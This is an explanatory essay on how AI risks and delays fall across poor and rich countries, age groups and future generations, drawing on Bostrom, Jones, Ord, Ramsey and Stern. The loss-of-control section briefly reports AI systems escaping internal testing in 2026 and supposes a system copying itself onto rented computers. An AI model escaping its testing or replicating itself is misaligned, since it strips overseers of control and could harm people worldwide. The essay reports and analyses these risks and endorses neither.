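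Economic damage is harder to compare, and dollar totals are misleading in much the same way as reported deaths. The pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States comes to about $48,000 per American. Someone who earns $1,000 a year could lose 40 years of income and still lose fewer dollars than that. Poorer governments may also take longer to repair the damage, because many are already heavily in debt and can't easily borrow more to support people who lose their work.

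### Cyberattacks

AI already helps people break into computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent in one competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in attacks. The report does not conclude whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It covers evidence only up to December 2025, before Mythos Preview made attacks easier still for those with access.

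Rich countries are probably the most likely to be hit. They have more money to steal and more machines to disable, whereas a clinic that keeps its records on paper is unaffected by the kind of attack that disables a hospital's computers. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors across most AI risks. In rich economies, information and finance already depend on computers almost everywhere.

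ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the latest edition of the main international comparison of countries' cyber defences. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, was still preparing the next edition in 2026. IT-Online reports that African countries had improved most since 2021, and that the least developed countries had also made gains but still needed help. The index uses information from contacts in each country about commitments such as laws, national strategies, training and teams that respond to attacks, so a government can score well and still fail to stop a serious attack.

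Confidence in those defences doesn't always rise with income. In a 2026 World Economic Forum survey, 84 percent of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were highly confident that their country could protect critical infrastructure, compared with 13 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. These are opinions, and the confident respondents may be wrong.

A country that is well connected but has no backup could be the worst off. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a mobile payment service. In a country where people mostly use cash, few would notice, and in a rich country people would pay by card. But if a country has mostly stopped using cash and has only one large payment service, shops can't sell food until someone repairs it, and the few people who know how may be working abroad. This is conjecture, because neither the index nor the survey measures the damage an attack would do.

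Poorer countries also benefit from the repairs that Glasswing partners made to widely used software. But a ministry whose old computers can't run the updated version would stay exposed, and attackers could study the repair to learn where the weakness was.

### Loss of control

A loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems weren't capable of causing one. The escapes from internal testing in the summer of 2026 fell far short of a lasting loss of control, but they make the report's judgment, which was based on 2025 models, less reassuring.

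According to the report, the danger depends partly on where people use a system and what they let it do. A model that can change the settings of a power grid could do more damage than one that answers customers' questions. Rich countries will probably give AI this kind of authority sooner, so a failure might hit them first, but the harm could spread to poorer ones. A system that could copy itself onto rented computers could do harm in countries where it has no customers, and countries that import their fuel and medicine would suffer if AI failures abroad stopped trade. A village that grows its own food might do better than a city in either case, but nobody has measured any of this.

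Extinction would kill everyone, whatever their country or income and however good their hospitals. About four-fifths of the dead would be in developing countries, because most people live there.

### Little say over a foreign developer

Poorer countries have good reason to want a say in release decisions. Suppose the rich and poor countries in the invented example would each gain 0.1 percent of a year's income from the release of a safe model. The rich country expects to lose 3 percent of a year's income from a missed danger, so it breaks even at a risk of about 3 percent. The poor country expects to lose 9.6 percent, so it breaks even at about 1 percent. At a risk of 2 percent, only the rich country would want the release.

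The second country would probably have no say. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company. Ghana could ban a model at home, but that wouldn't protect Ghanaians from a virus made with it elsewhere.

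Some poorer countries have more influence than others. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes growing differences among them as computing, money and models become more concentrated. India hosted the 2026 international summit on AI and has a market that developers want to reach, while a Pacific island state has much less to bargain with. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) ask whether countries that seem to be bystanders can still influence how governments deal with catastrophic AI risks. Tombe and Kilungu argue in *Priorities for Africa* that African states also need stronger national and regional measures, because global rules alone won't protect them.

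Governments without a frontier developer also know less about the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but most countries have to rely on what developers and foreign governments choose to publish. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report gives their governments a shared account of the evidence, but taking part doesn't let a country test an unreleased model or object to its release.

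Victims abroad are unlikely to be compensated after a disaster, because they may struggle to find a court that will hear them or to enforce a judgment. Even a successful claim might bring little money, because courts often base damages on lost earnings. Suppose an American model helps somebody start an outbreak that kills a teacher in Ghana who would have earned $3,000 a year for another 20 years. The lost earnings would be $60,000, compared with $1.2 million for an American teacher paid $60,000 a year. A developer that considered only damages would have 20 times as much reason to prevent the American's death. These wages are illustrative, and no AI catastrophe has yet tested how courts would treat such a claim.

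### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A stable climate is a global example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to protection against dangerous AI. If a developer spends $10 million to prevent an epidemic, people in Accra are safer too, but the developer can't charge them for it. Companies and governments therefore tend to spend too little on safety, and each has a reason to wait for others to pay.

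How outsiders can help depends on the kind of protection. Once someone invents a better way to test models, everybody can use it. But preventing reckless releases depends on every developer, because one careless developer can undo the work of all the careful ones. Disease control also depends on its weakest point. If a laboratory in Accra detects a new virus early, people in London gain time to prepare, so Britain has a selfish reason to help pay for the laboratory.

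The tools that provide this protection often aren't public goods themselves. Every country can use the same vaccine formula at once, but each dose protects only one person, and rich countries can buy the first doses. Developers can likewise limit a security model to chosen partners. Some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable, which gives governments a reason not to share them with rivals.

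In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argues that societies will flourish alongside very powerful AI only if they manage it as a global public good. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that if safety is everybody's responsibility, the few developers and governments with real control may escape blame. Poorer countries may also worry that safety rules will slow their own development. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but some have more than others. For AI, that could mean that countries with frontier developers pay for most of the testing and share the results.

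### Does using less AI protect poorer countries?

People in poorer countries use AI much less, which should protect them from some failures. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice, a clinic that has never used it won't act on that advice. A bank that doesn't let AI approve payments won't lose money when a model approves the wrong ones.

This objection is good for failures that mainly harm a model's users. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that has none. It fails for epidemics, because a virus made with a model's help can kill people who have never used the model.

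Low use may not last either. In ITU's *The ICT Development Index 2026* (2026), which measures how well countries are connected, low- and lower-middle-income economies improved the most. Internet access can also grow very quickly. In Myanmar, it rose from less than 1 percent of people in 2011 to about 44 percent by 2020, according to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). The internet brought information and work, but people also used it to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

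Abungu and colleagues argue that weak institutions and frequent armed conflict leave many poorer countries more exposed to advanced AI, even though other countries build it. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020. If AI made weapons cheaper or more effective, the damage could come first where people were already fighting, even if few of them used chatbots. Unlike the number of conflicts, this effect is predicted rather than measured.

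## How gains and losses divide by age among people alive now

Two people in the same family can have opposite interests in how fast AI develops. Suppose AI research would produce a better heart drug in 2030, but a cautious policy delays it until 2033. An 80-year-old woman with severe heart disease has a 30 percent chance of dying each year, so she has a 66 percent chance of dying during the delay. Her healthy 20-year-old grandson's chance is about 0.2 percent. But if developers hurry and cause a catastrophe that kills everyone in 2030, she loses about three years of life and he loses about 60.

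Delays in releasing medicines have always hurt the old and the sick most. With AI, moving too fast could also kill young people, who would lose nearly their whole lives. Two models estimate how much risk is worth taking for longer or richer lives. Both concern transformative AI, which would change how long everyone lives or how fast whole economies grow, so their estimates don't apply to the release of one ordinary AI model.

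### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might find cures. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

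The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom, a philosopher, is best known for warning about human extinction. Here he counts only the interests of people alive now. He presents this as one part of a moral view, not his overall verdict.

His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

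(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, which is the average person's break-even risk, measured in years of life instead of dollars. More generally, if people have *Y*₀ years left without superintelligence and *Y*₁ with it, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life in each case, launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *Y*₀) / (*q*₁ × *Y*₁)

If life becomes twice as good in addition to longer, the limit rises only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The assumed length of life matters far more, as the table shows for two people whose quality of life stays the same.

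| If the launch succeeds | Break-even risk with 10 years left | Break-even risk with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Both can expect 1,400 years | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Both live 20 years longer than otherwise | 66.7% | 25% |
| Both live 5 years longer than otherwise | 33.3% | 7.7% |

In the top row, age hardly matters, because both 10 and 60 years are tiny compared with 1,400. In the middle row, the older person risks 10 years to gain 20, while the younger person risks 60 for the same gain. So if superintelligence improved medicine without ending ageing, old and young would disagree sharply about whether to launch it at all.

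### How long each person would wait

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, people can also disagree about timing, even when both expect 1,400 years. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds the date that maximises expected years of life. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

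Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets the death rate at one divided by the years a person has left, so it is 0.1 for someone with 10 years left.

The next table assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105.

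| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

No launch date suits everyone. A person with 10 years left to live has a 72 percent chance of dying before the launch if the world waits 12.7 years. A person with 60 years left faces a 48 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe if the launch comes after four months.

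The best delay before release is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

These waits are probably too short for most people, because the model assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year until the launch. For someone with 40 years left, that chance is 2.5 percent a year. But only about 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 170,000 a day, since most people are at ages when death is rare. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months. Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.8 percent lengthens it to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for death rates rising with age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, and could wait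 a decade with less than a 1 percent chance of dying.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the average person's break-even risk then falls from 97 to 44 percent. It falls to 76 percent for the person with 10 years left and to 34 percent for the person with 60. With discounting, age therefore matters a great deal even if superintelligence ends ageing.

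It usually lengthens the best wait too. But if a successful launch would make life much better as well as longer, impatient people may prefer an earlier date because they don't want to wait for the improvement.

Extra years may also lose value as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the first model treats that as a fair bet. Allowing for this makes people in the model more cautious. In one case, where the risk starts at 50 percent and later life is twice as good, the best wait lengthens from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

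Safety research may also go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. Bostrom therefore often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. With a one-year pause, the person with 10 years left would still have about a 10 percent chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

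### Who counts as worst off

Some philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose in a catastrophe, and the old and sick may die before a launch becomes safer. He notes that people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

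The argument depends on who is worse off, an 80-year-old with little time left or a 20-year-old who has had little life so far. If having less time left makes someone worse off, the 80-year-old gets priority and the launch should come sooner. But some people think a full life lasts about 70 years and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the 80-year-old has already had a full life and the 20-year-old could miss out on one, so the launch should come later.

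Bostrom rejects the second view because much of what makes extra years in old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness, might disappear after a successful launch. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

That is a good reply to the claim that an 85th year is worth little, but a weaker reply to a complaint about fairness. If the grandson dies in a catastrophe, he will have lived 20 years, while his grandmother will have lived more than 80 even if the cure comes too late for her. Someone could value their future years equally and still think he has the stronger claim.

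### Why longer life counts for more than higher income

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He finds that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, it is best to use AI for 40 years and then stop, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, at a rate economists often assume, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not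 to use AI at all in either case.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of four possible results of AI. The first column shows the standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value.

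| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption has a small effect in the middle row because of how Jones measures wellbeing. He sets the value of a year of life at today's average American consumption to 6. Under the middle row's assumption, doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Since ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to 7 anyway, reaching it immediately is worth only a 7.1 percent risk of losing everything.

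The value of longer life has no such ceiling, because every extra year is worth at least 6. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Under the middle row's assumption, Jones's equations give a limit of about 26 percent for this change alone, compared with 4.9 percent for faster growth alone. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both affect how long people live.

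Jones doesn't divide people by age, but we can apply the middle row's assumptions to people with different amounts of time left. For faster growth alone, someone with 10 years left and someone with 60 years left would both accept a risk of about 5 percent. If AI also halved their death rates, the person with 10 years left would accept a 49 percent risk, while the person with 60 years left would accept 35 percent.

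Jones points out that poor people gain more wellbeing from a given rise in consumption than rich people do, so they would accept a larger risk for it. This assumes that the extra income reaches them.

### Is this like killing 97 percent of people?

Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to object that the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The reader considered the first even worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

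Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he wasn't calling it acceptable. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people would object to the lottery's unequal results. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but neither concerns average life expectancy. They therefore support the reader's main point that a gamble can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong.

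Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his own model, which counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He says many people think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower his limits.

Both models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Another reader objected that superintelligence could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse. If so, the break-even risk would be lower, although nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

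### Children and the survival of the world

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides healthy years for themselves, ordinary people want their children to live happy lives and don't want the world to end. A grandmother might refuse an operation whose failure would also kill her grandson, even if it could cure her.

Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That seems plausible for the timing of a cure, but less plausible for a risk of extinction. The grandson might accept some danger to save his grandmother, but she would probably not want him to risk 60 years of life to give her a few more. In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that people's wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis.

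Even a modest concern for the future can lengthen the wait before launch. One reader recalculated the basic model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent.

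That 10 percent is an average, and the sacrifice would fall mostly on the old. Someone expected to live another 10 years would have a 67 percent chance of dying during the 11-year wait.

### Who takes the gamble and who gets the cure

Nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. At 58, Häggström has fewer years left than the average person, but he still considers the gamble abhorrent. People's wishes may differ a great deal from what a calculation of their remaining years would suggest.

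Kulveit similarly complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. But one person's operation doesn't endanger anyone else, whereas a few people might decide for everybody whether to launch an AI. These decision-makers may also come mostly from one age group. Bostrom warns that if they are always too young and healthy to need a cure soon, each new group of decision-makers may find its own reasons to put off the launch.

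Delay also raises a problem of consent. The woman with heart disease can't opt out of a pause that leaves her without treatment. A majority vote might make a decision to release or delay more legitimate, but it wouldn't protect the minority who lose from that decision.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who would live longer. Suppose a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years for a tenth of the world's people and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The average rises from 40 to 176 years, which gives a break-even risk of 77 percent. But the tenth who benefit would accept a risk of up to 97 percent, while everyone else would accept none. If the people who decide expect to be among that tenth, a calculation based on their own interests will badly misrepresent everyone else's. Bostrom examines how timing affects people of different ages and incomes, but he leaves out unequal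 access to the benefits.

### What if superintelligence doesn't end ageing?

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he had chosen the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how much risk can be compatible with a longer life expectancy. Treatments designed by superintelligence might need years of clinical trials, like any other new drug.

The basic model depends heavily on rare but enormous gains, so even a small chance of ending ageing has a large effect. If that chance were only 1 percent, and a successful launch otherwise changed nothing, the break-even risk would be 58 percent for the person with 10 years left and 18 percent for the person with 60 years left. If someone doubts that a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth a 58 percent risk of dying now, they are rejecting the model's assumption that every extra year is equally valuable.

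People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Critics pointed to ordinary medical research, narrower forms of AI and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agrees that success with any of these would justify a longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when it would be much safer. He calculates how such a breakthrough would change the best time to launch but doesn't estimate how likely one is, so his results may overstate how much longer lives depend on superintelligence.

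### What an ordinary release could add

An ordinary AI model would probably prevent very few of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, so that figure is a poor measure of the harm from delaying one. Suppose an ordinary release would add one week to the average person's remaining 40 years of life. By Bostrom's simplest formula, the break-even risk of killing everyone would be about 0.05 percent, compared with 97 percent for a launch that gave people 1,400 years to live.

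An ordinary delay could matter more if it also delayed superintelligence. Suppose Anthropic's training delay postponed cures for every cause of death by three days, about as long as the AI Futures Project expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities. If the cures could reach everyone at once, the delay would lead to about 510,000 more deaths. That is an extreme upper limit, because even a superintelligence couldn't treat the whole world in a day. The delay would also give researchers three more days to prevent a catastrophe that could kill all 8 billion people.

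## What later generations stand to lose from catastrophe and from delay

Extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive now and prevent anyone from being born after them. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If the population would otherwise have stayed at 8 billion for the next 10,000 years, their remaining years would be 0.4 percent of the years of life lost.

Most catastrophes would be far smaller, and their effect on later generations would depend mostly on whether the world recovers. Suppose civilisation will last another 10,000 years, each as good as this one. The table measures losses in years, so a loss of 10 is as bad as losing 10 of those years.

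| What goes wrong | Years lost | Which later people lose |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster halves wellbeing, and the world recovers steadily over 40 years | 10 | Those born before the recovery ends |
| Permanent damage lowers wellbeing by 1 percent | 100 | Everyone |
| Extinction | 10,000 | Everyone who would have lived |
| An improvement of 1 percent arrives a year late | 0.01 | Almost nobody |
| An improvement of 1 percent never arrives | 100 | Everyone |

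Later generations lose as much from an improvement that never arrives as from permanent damage of the same size. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that few gains are lost forever, because if one person doesn't make a discovery, somebody else usually makes it later. A developer that withholds a safe model will therefore probably delay its benefits rather than cancel them. The benefits could be lost permanently if society settled on lasting rules or values before they arrived. People can also repair some of the damage from releasing a dangerous model, though they can't bring back an extinct species.

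Ord uses "existential catastrophe" for both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on his work, objects that this blurs two different ways of affecting the future. Extinction would prevent later generations from existing, whereas a permanent dictatorship would leave billions of people to suffer under it.

A one-year delay puts every later advance back by a year, but a permanent slow-down puts advances back by more the further off they are. If progress became 1 percent slower for good, an advance due in 100 years would come a year late, and one due in 1,000 years would come ten years late.

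### Who bears the cost of a delay

Suppose wellbeing stands at 100 points a year, rises by one point a year for 200 years and then stays at 300. If all progress stops for a year and then resumes, people are about one point worse off in each of the next 200 years. Those who live after that lose nothing, because wellbeing reaches 300 either way. The total loss is

(final level − present level) × length of delay = (300 − 100) × 1 = 200 points

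So a delay mainly hurts people who live while things are still improving, such as our children and grandchildren.

This way of measuring the loss from a delay is almost a century old. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and he credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with a shortcut to the answer. A nation that saves slightly less this year will reach its highest attainable level of enjoyment slightly later, so it will spend a little less time at that level and a little more at today's. Ramsey assumed that no disaster would destroy its savings, and he called the possibility of wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had left out.

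### Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what humanity loses by settling space later. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Humanity would then lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay. That looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, at least to somebody who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible.

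Bostrom concluded that such a person should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it.

Suppose the future lasts *T* years, all equally valuable, and ends on a fixed date. A delay that wastes *d* years costs *d*/*T* of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by *x* saves, on average, a fraction *x* of the total. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

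*x* > *d* / *T*

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Dividing 10 million by 0.01 gives a *T* of 1 billion years.

The argument works with a much shorter future too. If *T* is 10,000 years and the delay is one year, the risk has to fall by only 0.01 percent. If humanity had just 100 years left, the risk would have to fall by 1 percent.

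People lose less than this when an ordinary AI model is delayed, because they miss only the improvement it would have made to that year. If the model would make life 1 percent better, they lose 0.01 years from a year's delay, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would justify the delay. If the danger is the recoverable disaster in the table, in which they lose 10 years, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a thousand times as much. The case for extreme patience therefore applies only to models that could do permanent harm.

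These figures show how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A delay doesn't reduce the risk if the extra testing neither finds a problem nor changes what the developer does, and nobody can measure a change as small as one in a million.

### What breaks the calculation

Delay can add to the danger, because a reckless developer might catch up while a careful one waits, and other threats continue in the meantime. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from causes that the new technology would remove. Waiting one more year then means an expected loss of 0.1 percent of the future, ten times the 0.01 percent lost from starting a year later. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the technology's own risk by about 0.11 percentage points instead of 0.01.

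Faster progress could also bring the end of civilisation closer, as Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If civilisation will last until the sun burns out, delaying all progress by a year means one year fewer at its highest level. But if some future invention will destroy it, the delay postpones the end too, and people gain an extra year at today's level. Ord compares speeding up in that case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He concludes only that the past benefits of faster progress can't settle whether it is good overall.

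Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. If most of them were miserable, preventing extinction would do more harm than good. If the future could be good or bad, preserving it and reaching it sooner are both worth less, so the ratio *d*/*T* may hardly change. The ratio becomes meaningless only if the future is, on average, no better than extinction.

Delay loses much more value if growth compounds. If every year were 2 percent better than the one before, until the end, a one-year delay would reduce the total value by about 2 percent instead of 0.01 percent. But 2 percent growth for 10,000 years would multiply the value of a year by a number with 86 zeros, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long and suggests that it might instead grow with the cube of time as people spread through space. A delay would then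 reduce the total by about 4*d*/*T*, or 0.04 percent in the 10,000-year example.

### Whether a life that never begins is a loss

Bostrom's argument gives weight to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Many people think nobody can lose by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations harms nobody.

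Bostrom also considered this view. He wrote in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of 6 billion lives, a disaster he thought comparable to poverty and disease. Developing technology quickly would then matter much more, particularly if it might greatly extend the lives of people already alive. He returned to that possibility in 2026.

The best objection to Narveson's view starts with the case of a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Almost everyone agrees that creating that child would be wrong. If future misery counts against creating someone, it's hard to see why future happiness shouldn't count in favor of it. Some philosophers reply that a loss matters only if the person who suffers it exists at some point. On this view, the miserable child's suffering matters because that child would exist, but not creating a happy child deprives no one who ever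 exists.

People who count every happy life as a gain may have to prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion", and no theory that avoids it has won general agreement.

Someone unsure how much possible lives matter might give each one 1 percent of the weight of an existing life. The lives of the next 10,000 years would still count for about two and a half times as much as the remaining years of everyone alive. Critics distrust this kind of arithmetic because it can justify almost any sacrifice. A review of Ord's work in The New York Review of Books warns that giving the future its full weight could turn the living into its "moral slaves".

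### Different policies bring different people into being

Even people who do exist may struggle to show that an earlier decision harmed them. Who is born depends on exactly when parents conceive, and any large change in policy affects whom people meet and when they have children.

Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. But if the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born. If those who live in the poorer world still have lives worth living, it's hard to say using up the resources made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

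The non-identity problem gives no reason to worry more about catastrophe than about needless delay, or the reverse. Someone born in 2100 into a world left poorer by an AI-assisted epidemic would probably never have existed without the epidemic. The same is true of delay, since a world left poorer by it would probably also contain different people.

Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that nobody does wrong in such cases. More often, philosophers conclude that one future can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person, because what matters is how well people live, whoever they are. Others think a policy can violate later people's rights, such as the right to a decent start in life, even if those people would never have existed without it. Parfit doubted this, since people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right.

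Comparing how well people live, whoever they are, seems the best basis for policy. Few people would excuse ruining the climate because it changes who is born. On this approach, lasting damage and a needless lasting delay both count as losses. But the approach is most convincing when the same number of people will live in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey took the size of the future population as given. His theory can therefore measure the loss from delay but not from extinction.

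### Discounting later people's wellbeing

Economists give less weight to money that arrives later, partly because people can invest money they have now and partly because later generations will probably be richer. They disagree about whether to give less weight to later people's *wellbeing* just because they live later.

In his paper, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He had taken a more relaxed view of the future in an earlier private talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) credits the economist Ken-Ichi Akao with the explanation that Ramsey was describing his own attitude in the talk, but working out what a whole society should do in the paper.

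The best-known modern dispute is over climate change. In a 2006 review he led for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted future wellbeing by only 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. He also allowed for later people being richer, which brought his discount rate for money to 1.4 percent. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), that was much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. The low rate made large, immediate cuts in emissions look worthwhile.

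The choice of rate also changes the *d*/*T* calculation. The table assumes a future of 10,000 equally good years.

| Yearly discount on wellbeing | Weight given to a person's wellbeing 100 years from now | Cut in extinction risk that justifies wasting one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% |
| 3% | 5% | 3% |

Discounting future wellbeing strengthens the case for speed, because most of what extinction would destroy lies far in the future. Someone who discounts wellbeing by 3 percent a year should demand 300 times as much safety in return for a year's delay as someone who doesn't discount it at all.

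Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's conclusions depended on a near-zero time discount rate that few people would accept if they saw what it implied. He calculated that, by Stern's method, the world should be willing to pay 15 percent of its current consumption, about $7 trillion, to prevent a hypothetical climate loss of 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. He called that result absurd. Ramsey's rule is also demanding, requiring a family with an income of £500 to save about £300.

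Nordhaus also questioned whether fairness requires giving every generation equal weight. A society might instead aim to leave its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, or to do the most for the poorest generation, which would probably mean consuming more today. He expected investment in machines, education and research to make later people rich enough to deal with much of the damage themselves.

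The best argument against discounting later people's suffering is that their date of birth seems no better a reason to do so than their place of birth. Even a loss of 0.01 percent of output a year adds up to a whole year's output over 10,000 years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that steeply discounting harm just because it comes later is hard to defend, but it questions how much people today should give up for descendants who will probably be much richer.

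Nordhaus's argument is strong for losses that money can compensate for, such as those from slower growth or a recoverable disaster. It is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to use what earlier generations had invested. A fixed discount rate also hides what matters most in a dangerous release, which is that the developer's decision might change the chance of extinction. Stern's 0.1 percent treats that chance as outside anyone's control.

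### What slower growth takes from descendants

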